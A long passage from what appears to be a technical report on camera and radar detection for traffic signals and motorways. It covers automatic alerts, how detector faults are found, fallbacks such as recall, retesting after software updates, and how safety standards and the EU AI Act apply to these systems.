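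Operators may also stop patrolling their screens once they expect software to alert them. How much this matters depends on how many incidents they used to find by patrolling. Before the radar, English control rooms learned of stopped vehicles mainly from emergency calls, according to Tyler and colleagues, so they probably had little to lose by patrolling less. The loss may be greater in a tunnel where a few operators watch a small number of screens.

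A good reply to these objections is that operators without alerts also do badly. In a sample of live-lane breakdowns on a stretch of the M25 without radar, the control room took an average of 17 minutes to find out. That average excludes the most extreme cases and breakdowns that nobody reported, so it doesn't measure how many vehicles the control room missed entirely. In the Florida camera trial, most of the confirmed stopped vehicles were missing from the state's incident database, though few of these were likely to be urgent. This suggests that control rooms never hear about many stopped vehicles.

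A detector should therefore be judged against the earlier practice rather than a perfect operator. If it finds 85 per cent of stopped vehicles and the control room confirms those after one minute, while the rest take 17 minutes as before, the average time to find a stopped vehicle falls from 17 minutes to 3.4. If operators also patrol less, so that a missed vehicle takes 40 minutes to find, the average is still 6.9 minutes.

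So the reply is right on average, but in the second case 15 people in every 100 wait 23 minutes longer than they would have without the detector. An authority can check for this by recording how it first learned of each incident and tracking the delay for those the detector missed. If that delay grows after the detector goes into service, the authority can bring back scheduled camera patrols, starting with the stretches of road where detection is weakest.

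### Responding before anyone has confirmed

An automatic first response saves the time operators take to confirm an alert. M25 operators took 50 seconds on average to classify an alert. In that time, about 17 vehicles reach the obstruction in a lane carrying 1,200 vehicles an hour. The saving is larger when operators are busy.

England combines the two approaches, setting warning signs automatically but leaving lane closures to an operator. Of the 1,719 alerts in the regulator's sample, 97.1 per cent changed a sign. One authority that Sharpe and colleagues interviewed also puts up warning signs as a precaution while it waits for confirmation. If it has no camera at the location, it sends the police or the road operator to look.

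But drivers then see the false alerts too. Suppose each of the 167 daily false alerts sets a warning for four minutes, and ten real incidents each set one for half an hour. False warnings then make up 11 of the 16 hours of display time. Drivers who repeatedly pass a warning and find nothing have little reason to slow down for the next one. Even a correct warning can look false, because many stopped vehicles drive off within a couple of minutes.

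England was already using the automatic signs in 2022, when most radar alerts were false. For 2025, the Office of Rail and Road reported a false-alert rate of 5 per cent, excluding unverified alerts. Even with that exclusion, the lower rate makes using the signs much easier to defend.

Tyler and colleagues also considered having the radar's alerts set speed limits automatically. England's queue detection system already sets limits automatically, and each request lasts at least four minutes, which would give an operator time to check the alert. Tyler and colleagues regarded radar-triggered limits as a long-term ambition because they would need very high confidence in the alerts, and the radar had only a few months of results. Location errors were one reason for caution, since 47 of the 2,925 alerts on the M25 placed the vehicle on the wrong carriageway. In those cases, an automatic response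 would have slowed the wrong drivers and failed to warn those approaching the vehicle.

| Automatic response | Harm if the detector is wrong | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | Drivers learn to ignore it | Few false warnings per sign, and the correct carriageway |
| Lower speed limit | Delay, sudden braking, less respect for limits | The same, over a long period and in all weathers |
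| Lane closure | Traffic may move into the lane where the vehicle is standing | The same, and the correct lane |
| Cancelling a warning or reopening a lane | Traffic returns at full speed to people still in the road | How often the detector loses a vehicle that has not moved |

The last row needs the strongest evidence because a missed detection removes protection that people are relying on, as it does with a signal that shortens a pedestrian's crossing time. On the M25, 13 per cent of the alerts that cleared without an operator's classification seem to have cleared too early. With a detector like that, a control room could reasonably let an alert switch a warning on, but an operator should have to see that the lane is empty before anyone switches the warning off.

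## Noticing faults and changes in service, and falling back

An operator or a signal controller can compensate for a failed detector only once the failure is known. The equipment can report some failures, such as lost video, a picture washed out by fog, or a camera that the wind has turned. Other failures produce no fault report. For example, a detector that has started to miss cyclists still places calls for cars.

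### Faults the equipment can report

The basic check is a heartbeat, a short message that the detector sends at regular intervals. If several in a row fail to arrive, the controller or control room treats the detector as failed. The value of a heartbeat as evidence depends on what has to work before it is sent. One that the camera's computer sends whenever it has power is little evidence that detection works, but one that the software sends only after analysing a frame that differs from the last also rules out lost and frozen video.

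Software can check whether a camera has moved by comparing the positions of fixed objects in the picture, such as a kerb or a signpost, with their positions in a stored view. The comparison has to detect small movements. If a camera 10 metres above the road tilts upwards by one degree, a detection zone that covered the road 80 metres away now covers it 93 metres away.

Image-quality tests measure contrast or sharpness and reject any picture below a set limit. These tests can fail in the weather they are meant for. Econolite's *Safety Awareness Notice Autoscope Vision SB0002* (2018) concerns a camera that should place recall when fog removes the contrast. A report from the field showed that the camera could place recall too late as fog thickened, or end it too early as fog lifted. At those times, the picture passed the test although the software could not detect vehicles properly.

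Cubic's *Camera Scene Contrast* (2024) describes a similar fault in snow. Changes in contrast prevented another make of camera from detecting vehicles properly, but the system registered no fault and placed no recall. While working on the underlying cause, Cubic issued a patch that adds the missing recall.

### Faults that show in the calls

An image test can fail along with the image, so Econolite recommends a second check, in the controller or the central computer, that uses only the calls. If no calls arrive within a set period, the controller puts the phase on recall. Econolite says many agencies do not switch this check on. *Automated Identification of Traffic Detector Malfunctions* (Smaglik, Riffle and colleagues, 2022) lists three checks available in one make of controller software: no calls for too long, one call that lasts too long, and too many calls in a set period.

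The period without calls needs to be chosen carefully because a quiet road is sometimes empty. If vehicles arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, the chance that none arrives for T hours is e^(−λT). On a side road with 60 cars an hour, the chance of an empty ten minutes is about 1 in 22,000, so ten minutes without a call almost certainly means a fault. At night, with 4 cars an hour, the chance is 51 per cent. A longer setting at night would avoid needless recall, but a driver whom the camera misses might have to wait for the whole period. A short setting is probably better at most junctions, since a false trigger only gives an empty side road some unnecessary greens.

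These checks catch only gross failures. Smaglik and colleagues give the example of a detector that repeatedly fails for three minutes and then works for one. A call in each working minute can restart the timer, so the controller never applies recall. A camera that misses one vehicle in five would also pass all three checks.

### Silent faults

A second sensor can reveal some of these partial failures. Grossman and colleagues looked for camera faults at six Minnesota sites that also had older detectors. They calculated how many vehicles passed and how long the detection zones were occupied for both kinds of detector, then looked for periods that departed from past averages. They counted an unusual period as a camera fault only if the older detectors showed nothing unusual, so that a quiet public holiday would not be mistaken for a fault.

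The accuracy of the second sensor limits the method. Smaglik and colleagues cite an earlier Oregon study of zones covered by both a loop and another type of detector, in which only 42 per cent passed a comparison with human observation.

Checking the total count would not reveal a camera that misses cyclists. If cyclists make up 3 per cent of road users, missing all of them lowers the count by 3 per cent, which is less than traffic normally varies from day to day. Comparing the count with one from a loop detector in the road may not reveal the fault either, because the loop may miss the same cyclists. People therefore have to watch samples of video, choosing the times without knowing what the software reported.

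If a camera detected 95 per cent of cyclists in its original test, reviewers who check 60 cyclists every three months should find about three misses each time. Eight or more would occur by chance only about one time in 100, so eight is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. This threshold would almost always reveal a fall to 70 per cent, but would reveal a fall to 90 per cent only about one time in four. Detecting smaller declines reliably requires larger samples or several quarters' combined results.

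### Falling back at a signal

When a camera fails, the least disruptive response is to use another detector in its place. Smaglik and colleagues describe a controller setting that specifies a substitute for each detector. If no substitute is available, the next step is a constant call or recall on the affected phases.

Detection equipment should place a constant call automatically when it loses power. The Federal Highway Administration notes that loop detectors with relay outputs fail "on", so that a power loss places a constant call. Some early electronic units failed the other way. The agency reports that the controller then gets no call and skips the phase. An engineer can find out which way a camera system fails by unplugging it before the junction opens.

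Recall can give each phase either its minimum or its maximum green. Suppose a side road has a minimum green of 7 seconds, a maximum of 25 and a 90-second cycle, and a queue needs about 3 seconds to start and 2 seconds for each car. Minimum recall then serves two cars a cycle, or 80 an hour. If 150 cars an hour arrive, the queue keeps growing and some drivers may eventually ignore the red. Maximum recall serves up to 440 cars an hour, but takes another 18 seconds from the main road in every cycle, even when the side road is empty. It might be sensible to use minimum recall at night and maximum recall at busy times.

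Recall does not restore every function of the camera. Drivers on fast approaches lose their protection against a badly timed yellow, and cyclists who would get a longer green when the camera recognised them get only the ordinary minimum. The fallback settings therefore need a minimum green long enough for cyclists, and the full pedestrian clearance time wherever the camera could shorten it.

If many detectors fail, or adaptive software loses its measurements, the controller can revert to a fixed-time plan. The plan serves everyone in turn, including pedestrians if it gives them a walk signal in every cycle. It also causes delay, which grows as traffic changes and the plan becomes outdated, so an authority should review its stored plans even if it hardly ever uses them.

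Flashing is for failures of the signals themselves. The Florida Department of Transportation's *Traffic Engineering Manual* (2009) lists a controller malfunction and conflicting displays among the causes of an automatic change to flashing. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Flashing Operation* says that automatic flashing should always be red on all sides, although a busy main street may have flashing yellow during routine maintenance. Caltrans (2026) requires the flashing to continue even if the controller or the conflict monitor is removed or switched off. A failed camera alone does not justify flashing, because recall keeps the normal greens and clearance times.

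| Fallback | Main cost | Hazard that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum recall | Some greens for empty roads | Queues that the minimum green cannot clear |
| Maximum recall | Long waits on other approaches | Yellow may catch fast vehicles at a bad moment |
| Fixed-time plan | Delay, especially if the plan is old | As above, plus any movement the plan omits |
| All-red flashing | Every driver has to stop | Drivers misjudge whose turn it is, and pedestrians have no walk signal |
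| Dark signals | No control at all | Drivers may not notice the junction, particularly at night |

Signals go dark when they lose power, and no engineer would choose this as a fallback. Where a dark junction would be dangerous, a battery can keep the signals running or flashing until a crew arrives.

Any fallback also has to notify someone. Grossman and colleagues report that detection failures in the cold winter of 2021 forced Minnesota to put several junctions on recall, and they describe undiscovered failures as a safety hazard. If recall starts automatically and nobody receives a message, a junction can stay on recall for months.

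### Returning to normal

If the same limit starts and ends the fallback, the junction will switch back and forth when picture quality hovers around that limit. Using two limits and a waiting time avoids this. On a contrast scale from 0 to 100, for example, the controller might start recall when contrast stays below 30 for 10 seconds and end it only after contrast has stayed above 45 for 15 minutes. These figures are illustrative, but leaving recall is deliberately harder than entering it, because entering too early wastes green time, while leaving too early can strand a driver.

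Good contrast does not prove that detection has recovered, as the fog fault showed. A stronger condition would also require the camera's own calls to return to a normal pattern. The controller can check this if it applies the recall itself and continues to record what the camera sends. If the camera places the constant call instead, that call hides the pattern the controller needs to check.

Signals also need a pause when they leave flashing mode, because drivers have been taking turns. The Delaware Administrative Code's *Flashing Operation* recommends six seconds of steady red after all-red flashing before normal operation resumes.

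### Falling back on a motorway

Motorways have no equivalent of recall, because no setting can treat every lane as if it contained a stopped vehicle. When detection fails, the authority has to reduce the danger by other means until detection returns. England's record shows how often such failures happen, although its stopped vehicle detectors use radar, not cameras.

The Office of Rail and Road reports that the radar was available 98.7 per cent of the time in 2025, against a target of 98 per cent. "Available" means working and unaffected by faults or by power or technology outages. At that rate, an average radar is unavailable for about 114 hours a year. The 98.7 per cent figure covers fewer radars in the first half of the year, when some were switched off because of roadworks.

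All-lane-running motorways had 280 power and system outages in 2025. Power failures caused 207 of them, or 74 per cent, and the rest were failures or maintenance of National Highways' own systems. National Highways has been moving equipment to metered electricity supplies, because the network operator has to warn metered customers before it cuts the power. The planned share of power outages rose from 29 per cent in 2024 to 44 per cent in 2025, which the regulator welcomed. But total power outages also rose, from 146 to 207, so unplanned ones increased from about 104 to about 116. Many may have been minor, since some outages in the 2024 log affected no equipment.

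On 2 April 2025, a system failure cut off the motorway cameras nationally for three and a half hours, except in the Dartford and Hindhead tunnels. It later affected all the emergency roadside telephones. The regulator's account does not list the radar among the affected equipment, so alerts could presumably still arrive, but operators had no camera images to check them against. If detection had also relied on the cameras, the same failure would have stopped the alerts as well.

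A local power cut can disable different detection technologies at once. One on 28 June 2025 left about 1.3 km of the M25 without radar, cameras, traffic sensors, signs and signals for almost 34 hours. National Highways reduced speeds and sent traffic officers to patrol. It did the same when three neighbouring cameras failed on the M3. One repair within 48 hours cut the affected length there to about 900 metres.

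Lower speeds help, since braking distance at 50 mph is about half that at 70 mph. Patrols are a slow substitute for detection. A patrol that passes every 20 minutes finds a stopped vehicle after 10 minutes on average, whereas the radar took about 16 seconds in its 2025 tests. Long outages therefore require stronger measures, such as closing a lane. An authority also needs a way to display the lower limit when the outage has disabled the signs.

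### Why availability says nothing about accuracy

Availability measures how long equipment is working, regardless of what it detects. A camera that misses every cyclist can be available for 100 per cent of the year. In England, one M1 scheme missed its radar detection target for the third year running while national availability stayed above target throughout 2025.

The share of stopped vehicles that the radar reports is its coverage multiplied by its availability and its detection rate. If the radar covers 95 per cent of the road, is available 98.7 per cent of the time and detects 85 per cent of the vehicles it should, it reports about 80 per cent of all stopped vehicles. Even after a correct detection, drivers may pass a blank sign, because the electronic message signs on these motorways were available for only 89 to 92 per cent of the time in each month of 2025.

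### Slow change

Some failures develop gradually, such as when a branch grows across part of the view or dirt builds up on the lens. Automatic comparisons with the recent past can miss these failures completely. If a camera's calls fall by 1 per cent a week, no week looks much worse than the month before, but after a year the camera places about 40 per cent fewer calls. The comparison therefore needs a fixed reference, such as the results from the original test, and should match the season, so that January is compared with an earlier January.

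Inspection and cleaning prevent some faults. Grossman and colleagues report that Hennepin County spends $188,000 to $218,000 a year on cleaning lenses at 450 junctions, or about $420 to $480 per junction. St Paul cleans its cameras every year and after major winter storms, and reviews all its systems every three weeks and after strong winds.

Vegetation can reduce the area a detector covers without affecting its availability. The Office of Rail and Road has recommended that National Highways develop a robust way to measure changes in its radar's coverage, and the company was still working on one in 2025. For a camera, an inspector can compare each detection zone with the current picture in both summer and winter, since summer leaves may block a view that is clear in winter.

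Road layouts change more suddenly. If a contractor repaints the lanes and nobody redraws the zones, the camera may place calls for the wrong phase. The Office of Rail and Road reported in 2025 that National Highways switched off much of the technology, lowered speed limits and increased camera coverage during the English roadworks that added emergency areas. The fallback should likewise replace camera detection during roadworks. The contractor should tell the signal or tunnel team before moving a lane, and detection should resume only after a new check of every zone.

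The people and vehicles on the road change too. A network trained before cargo bikes or electric scooters became common may detect them poorly, and the original test may have included none. Reviewers should record any new type of road user they see in the sampled video. Once a new type appears regularly, testers can stage enough passes to measure how well the software detects it.

### When an update requires a new test

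A software update can suddenly change performance at every site that receives it. Retesting is necessary after any change to the detection model, its thresholds or timers, the zones, the camera's exposure or compression, or the frame rate. A change to an operator's screen layout may require only rerunning recorded test video to confirm that the calls are identical.

The Georgia Department of Transportation's *Detection Systems Standard Operating Guide* (2022), an internal draft, requires suppliers to report software and firmware updates. If a supplier fails to do so, its product is removed from the approved list until the department re-evaluates it. The guide also requires re-evaluation after significant hardware or firmware upgrades, and at set intervals. These rules are useful, but the letter reporting a change must state that the change will not affect quality or reliability, when the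 authority needs to find out whether it will.

Georgia's accuracy test has weaknesses as a retest. It compares 24 hours of calls with a manual count, and the total for each phase must be between 1 per cent below and 3 per cent above the count. False calls can cancel out missed vehicles. If 2,000 vehicles pass and the camera misses 100 but places 100 false calls, the error is zero. Suppliers may also ask to postpone the test in bad weather, so a product can pass without being tested in the conditions most likely to make it fail.

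A harmful change can pass a short retest in good conditions. The retuning at Rantoul made one system miss many more vehicles in the straight-on lane, but only at night. Medina and colleagues found that the share missed in that lane by day fell from 3.2 to 2.1 per cent, so a daytime test would have suggested a slight improvement.

Changing a setting can affect detection as much as changing the software. Another vendor at Rantoul changed how long a stationary object would stay distinct from the stored background, lowering the minimum to 90 seconds. The tests showed no dropped calls after the change, but at a junction where drivers can wait two minutes, the same setting might make the system stop detecting a car before its signal turns green.

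A long retest delays an update that may repair a dangerous fault. Econolite promised its fog correction within three days of the notice, and an authority that spent two months testing it would have kept the known fault for that time. The solution is to make the junction safe by other means while testing continues. Econolite advised agencies to use the controller's check for missing calls, and to keep it on after the update. Cubic suggested manual recall during the snow.

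### Running a new version silently, and going back

The safest way to test a new version on real traffic is to run it alongside the old one. The old version keeps controlling the signals or sending alerts, while the new one analyses the same scene and its output is only recorded. The tests at Rantoul worked this way, with the three products in a separate cabinet and another camera system running the junction. If both versions share a computer, the tester has to confirm that the extra work does not lower the frame rate.

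People then review the moments when the versions disagree. Suppose over four weeks the new version detects 60 road users that the old one missed, and misses 30 that the old one detected. If the versions were equally good, a split that uneven would be very unlikely, so the new one is better overall. But suppose 14 of the 90 were cyclists, and the new version missed 12 of them. If the versions were equally good at detecting cyclists, the new one would do at least this badly less than one time in 100. The update detects more road users overall but makes the junction worse for cyclists, so it should not go live there unless cyclists have recall and a long enough green.

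As in any comparison of two detectors, reviewers also need to watch some randomly chosen video. The silent run has to include the difficult conditions in the safety case, or the authority has to keep the fallback on in any missing conditions until it has results for them.

In a silent run, the new version's calls have no effect on traffic, so the run cannot show whether an extra false call every few minutes would create a queue on the main road, or whether operators would ignore a new type of alert. The first live installations should therefore be at a few varied sites that staff can watch closely. England likewise began its 2023 radar upgrade with three pilot schemes.

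Before a new version goes live, the authority should write down what will make it return to the old one. Suitable triggers include a road user who is missed and waits longer than the acceptable maximum, a clear rise in misses for any group of road users, or more false alerts than the control room can check. One serious miss may justify going back before the evidence is statistically convincing, because the old version already has test results.

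Operators can return to the previous version only if its software, zone drawings and thresholds are still stored and compatible with the equipment. A technician should practise the return at one site, and night staff need the authority to order it. If the old version has a security flaw or no longer runs, operators should put a junction on recall instead, or follow the outage plan on a motorway.

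## The standards and laws that apply

Few of the tests and fallbacks described so far are legal requirements. Each existing rule covers only part of the system, such as junction equipment, risk management in tunnels, or the sale and use of AI. Some of these rules are laws, while others bind a supplier only if the buyer writes them into the contract.

| Rule | What it covers | Force | Does it set an accuracy level for cameras? |
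|---|---|---|---|
| EN 12675, EN 50556 | Signal controllers and installations in Europe | Contract or national rules | No |
| NEMA TS 2 | Signal cabinets in the United States | Contract | No |
| Purchasing rules such as Georgia's | Detectors | Condition of approval or sale | Yes |
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety functions in any industry | Voluntary | Only through a target for the whole function |
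| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions | Guidance | No |
| GG 104 | Risk on England's motorways and major trunk roads | Binding on National Highways' projects | No |
| Directive 2004/54/EC | Tunnels over 500 metres on the main European network | Law | No |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI, including some traffic systems | Law, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | No, but the provider must declare one |

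### Signal equipment and detectors

EN 12675, last revised in 2017, sets functional safety requirements for signal controllers in Europe. It covers dangerous controller faults, such as conflicting greens, and how the controller must respond to them. A camera's failure to detect a waiting road user is not such a fault, because the controller is working correctly when it skips a phase that has no call. A junction can therefore comply fully with EN 12675 even if its camera misses a driver on a side road, who then waits at a red light indefinitely.

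EN 50556 (2018) covers the whole traffic signal system, including its detectors. It deals with electrical safety, weather resistance, testing, installation and maintenance. An authority can use it to reject a camera with a leaking housing, but a camera that meets the standard may still miss cyclists.

In the United States, most agencies specify either a Californian-style cabinet or one that follows TS 2, a standard from the National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA). TS 2 covers the controller, the conflict monitor and the connections between them, and requires equipment to work from −34 to 74 °C. It specifies inductive loop detectors in detail, including the small motorcycle they have to detect. A camera system that imitates a loop detector's output can plug into the same cabinet without passing an equivalent detection test.

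Accuracy requirements therefore come mainly from buyers. Georgia's requirement, described earlier, compares total calls with a manual count, so false calls can cancel out missed vehicles. In Britain, the organisation TOPAS publishes specifications and registers products whose manufacturers have supplied evidence of compliance. It has separate specifications for detecting vehicles, people waiting at the kerb and people on the crossing. This is sensible because a camera that is good enough to extend a green light may not be good enough to time a pedestrian's crossing. British law stopped requiring government approval of signal equipment in 2016, so registration matters only if the buyer asks for it.

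The US Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, the national standard for signs and signals, lets engineers install equipment that extends the clearance time for slow pedestrians instead of setting the normal time for a slower walking speed. Slow pedestrians whom the equipment misses get only the shorter normal time. The manual does not specify a detection rate for such equipment, so an authority that uses this option has to set one itself.

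### Integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety functions, and many industries base their own standards on it. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for how reliable a safety function has to be. If the function has to act no more than once a year, the level depends on how often it fails when needed. If it has to act more often or continuously, the level depends on the number of dangerous failures per hour. The table converts the hourly rates into years.

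| Level | Share of demands on which it fails | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

Road detectors fail far more often than these hourly rates allow. In 2025, the English radar missed 140 stopped vehicles in 25 tests of 24 hours each, or about one every four hours per scheme. The limit for SIL 1 is one dangerous failure in about 100,000 hours. Even if only one miss in 1,000 counted as dangerous, the radar's failure rate would be more than 20 times the limit.

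The radar is still worth having, since National Highways estimates that it more than halves the risk from vehicles stopped in live lanes. But the lowest safety integrity level (SIL) for a function that is needed only occasionally corresponds to reducing a risk at least tenfold, so an authority should not claim a SIL for a detector that only halves it. It is better to set integrity requirements for the conflict monitor and the controller's protected timings, and to design the rest of the system to tolerate missed detections.

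The targets look more achievable for rare events. A tunnel may have less than one wrong-way driver a year, so the relevant measure is the share of events missed. By the rule of three, about 30 staged detections without a miss support a failure rate below 1 in 10, the limit for SIL 1. A crew could stage 30 events in a few nights. But these tests would establish the detection rate only for the staged events, and the standard has other requirements for hardware and software development.

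### Why a learned model fits badly

IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic ones. A power supply fails at random because its parts wear out, and engineers can estimate the failure rate from many identical units. Software does not wear out, and its failures are systematic. If a neural network misses a cyclist in a particular frame, it will normally do so every time it analyses that frame, and so will every other copy of the network.

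One can still measure how often the network misses people on the road, but the result depends on the road as well as the software. Suppose a network misses 1 cyclist in 1,000 by day and 1 in 10 on wet nights. It misses about 2 in every 1,000 at a junction where 1 per cent of cyclists arrive on wet nights, and about 21 where 20 per cent do. The software is the same at both junctions, so a supplier cannot honestly quote a single failure rate for it.

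To address systematic failures, IEC 61508 relies on engineers writing a detailed specification, reviewing the design against it and testing that the code meets it. But nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, which is why developers train a network to recognise one. Reviewing the network's millions of numerical weights one by one would not help either. Some standard measures of testing, such as code coverage, also lose their meaning, because analysing a single photograph of an empty road can run almost every line of the network's code.

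The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults in a safety system above SIL 1. It is often quoted as advising against all AI above that level, but it does not settle whether a learned detector is acceptable.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, addresses this gap. It classifies an AI component by how the system uses it and how well existing safety methods apply to it. A camera that can shorten a pedestrian's clearance time is part of a safety function and makes its decisions automatically. A camera that only extends green lights might fall into the category for AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly. AI that is separated strictly enough from the safety function cannot affect it.

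The report sorts the technology itself into three classes. The first covers the simplest models, for which existing safety standards are sufficient. In the second, developers can identify the properties that matter, such as robustness to fog, and find additional methods to demonstrate them. In the third, no known set of methods is adequate. A modern vehicle detector probably belongs in the second class, at least for clearly stated operating conditions. The report offers guidance but sets no requirements, so suppliers cannot comply with it as they can with EN 12675. A planned three-part specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to add requirements, guidance and worked examples.

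ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, deals with harm from a system that has no fault but is not good enough for the situation. A camera blinded by low sun is a typical case. A road authority could use the standard's method of searching for the conditions in which a working system becomes unsafe. It can then organise the evidence with a method such as AMLAS, a published pattern for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe.

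### Risk assessment on English roads

GG 104 is National Highways' standard for assessing safety risk on motorways and major trunk roads. It requires a project team to consider road users, road workers and anyone else affected, to establish how safe the road is before a change, and to set a safety objective for after the change. The team then identifies hazards, chooses controls and checks whether its assumptions were right once the change is in service. Larger and less familiar changes require more work.

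The GG 104 approach suits camera detection better than a failure-rate target does, because it starts from the harm. A team removing a hard shoulder has to assess the risk to people in stopped vehicles, and the detector is one of several controls. But GG 104 doesn't specify how many events an adequate test needs or how to allow for vehicles that the detector misses. A team could therefore list "automatic incident detection" as a control and assume that it reduces risk more than it does. To prevent this, the team can state in the assessment what detection rate, coverage and availability it has assumed, and what will happen if the measured values are lower.

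Most traffic signals in England are on local roads, where GG 104 is not mandatory.

### Tunnels

Directive 2004/54/EC sets minimum safety requirements for tunnels over 500 metres long on the trans-European road network. Annex I requires every such tunnel with a control centre to have video monitoring and a system that automatically detects traffic incidents, such as stopped vehicles, "and/or fires". A control centre is compulsory in tunnels longer than 3,000 metres with more than 2,000 vehicles per lane a day, but the requirement also applies to shorter tunnels whose operators choose to provide one.

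Because the directive says "and/or", a fire detection system could satisfy the requirement without detecting stopped vehicles. The directive also lets operators use loops or radar to find incidents and cameras only to view them. It sets no detection rate, time limit or ceiling on false alerts. The Dutch target of 99.9 per cent within 10 seconds is a national addition. The 490-metre English tunnel in the Southwick Hill trial would have been slightly too short for the directive to apply.

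The directive comes close to requiring a safety case. Before a tunnel opens, its manager must compile safety documentation and obtain an independent safety officer's opinion, and an administrative authority must approve the opening. Inspections follow at least every six years. A tunnel manager who relies on camera detection can include the results of staged tests in the documentation, which gives the authority more information than a list of installed equipment would.

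### Which traffic systems count as high-risk AI in the EU

The AI Act places its most demanding product requirements on high-risk systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic, a use listed in Annex III. The main guide to this entry is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. The consultation was open until 23 July, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the guidance as a draft in mid-November. Even a final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

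For the duties to apply, a product must first be an AI system, which means it infers from its input how to produce an output. A neural network clearly does this, but older software that subtracts a stored background by fixed rules may not. A less capable detector could therefore be exempt from duties that apply to a better one.

Classification also depends on the intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, technical documents and advertising. The European Commission points out that a disclaimer does not keep a system out of the high-risk category if the provider's brochures promote a high-risk use. Buyers can also take on a provider's duties. For example, a city that buys vehicle-counting software and connects it to traffic signals may have changed the intended purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system.

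The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly, control systems that give some road users priority, and software that recognises overweight loads on weak bridges. The Commission excludes analytics that help optimise traffic flow but do not directly trigger any change in traffic management, and software that predicts when equipment will need maintenance.

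A camera that calls a phase or extends a green therefore seems to be in the high-risk category, and one that only counts vehicles for next year's timing plan is not. This division is workable but does not depend on how severe the harm could be. A camera that extends greens on a slow road fits the Commission's high-risk example, but it is unclear whether the category includes a camera that alerts an operator to vehicles stopped on a fast road.

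The Commission's reasons for its examples are not always consistent. It excludes traffic analytics partly because traffic systems can function without them. But in the bridge example, it treats the AI being unnecessary for managing the bridge as a sign that the AI is an additional safety component, like an emergency button. Whether a road can operate without the software is therefore a poor test, on its own, of whether the software is a safety component.

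The Commission also advises considering whether a backup could prevent the harm. This advice might help a supplier argue that a signal camera is not a safety component, because the controller and conflict monitor already prevent conflicting greens. The argument fails if the camera can shorten a pedestrian's clearance time, since neither safeguard would protect a pedestrian the camera misses.

### The changed definition of a safety component

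When the European Commission published its draft, the Act defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or one whose failure endangers people or property. The Commission gave the example of software that makes a gas appliance more efficient. Although its purpose is not safety, the software would be a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire. The Commission also counted false negatives as failures, so a missed pedestrian could count as one.

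In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, including this definition. According to its recitals, the old wording was unclear and could make too many systems high-risk. A system now has a safety function only if the provider's intended purpose for it includes preventing or reducing risks to people or property, which excludes systems meant solely for efficiency, convenience or automation.

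This gives suppliers a reason to describe a signal camera as a tool for reducing delay. That description would be hard to defend if the camera also protects fast vehicles from a badly timed yellow light or gives slow pedestrians more time to cross. Anyone relying on the draft's discussion of dangerous failures should check it against the amended Article 3(14), because the draft explains the earlier definition.

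### An alert that an operator must confirm

In the earlier example of a van stopped on a motorway, the software only alerts an operator, who decides whether to close the lane. Two common arguments for treating such a system as low-risk are unsound.

The European Commission states that human involvement has no effect on whether a system falls within an Annex III use, so a camera-based alert system is not excluded just because a person makes the decision. Article 6(3) offers an exemption for systems that only prepare for the operator's assessment, but the Commission limits this to general information and excludes specific evaluations of a case. "Vehicle stopped in lane 2" is a specific evaluation. In *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald also expects the exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects it does more than a supporting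 task. The alert system's classification therefore depends on whether the alert has a safety function.

A stopped-vehicle alert arguably has a safety function, because the Commission's list of such functions includes monitoring and detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm. The Commission also gives a water-pressure sensor as a high-risk example, although a sensor normally only reports a problem. In the electricity sector, it includes software that detects anomalies to support decisions about critical functions, such as shutdown procedures. Closing a motorway lane looks like a similar decision.

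The draft also supports the opposite view. The Commission excludes software that warns a grid control centre of a likely outage, because the operator decides what to do and the warning is only one of several precautions. It also excludes patrol robots in heating plants that can detect a problem but cannot intervene. The safety functions it lists all protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, whereas a stopped van endangers people more than the road.

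That last objection is weaker than it looks. Recital 55 of the Act describes safety components as protecting either the infrastructure or the health and safety of people, so the draft seems narrower than the law it interprets. The grid example is also a poor match in one respect. The Commission reasons that a false warning would not cause an outage, but this does not address missed events, which are usually the dangerous errors on a motorway.

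The electricity examples are hard to reconcile because software that detects "anomalies in data patterns" in an operating grid appears on both the high-risk and the excluded lists. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of examples, repeats the overlap. The best way to distinguish them is probably by how much safe operation depends on the software. The high-risk version supports decisions about critical functions, while the excluded versions give an operator more options or serve as one precaution among several.

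Under this test, the same product can be high-risk on one road and not on another. On a motorway with a hard shoulder, regular patrols and other ways of finding breakdowns, an alert that only prompts an operator is probably not high-risk. The argument for high-risk status is stronger in a tunnel where detection is the main way of discovering incidents, or on a road that has lost its hard shoulder, because the alert is no longer just an extra precaution. It is stronger still if the alert sets a warning sign before anyone confirms it, because the software then directly triggers a change in traffic management. These classifications are not settled, but an authority can avoid the dispute by requiring high-risk compliance in the contract.

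### Designated critical entities

Many cameras could also fall outside the Act because of who uses them, regardless of what they do. The European Commission interprets the Act as covering infrastructure AI only when the organisation using it is a critical entity, meaning one that a member state has identified under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 law on keeping essential services running. For road traffic, critical entities can be road authorities or operators of intelligent transport systems. Public bodies are excluded if traffic management is not an essential part of their general activity.

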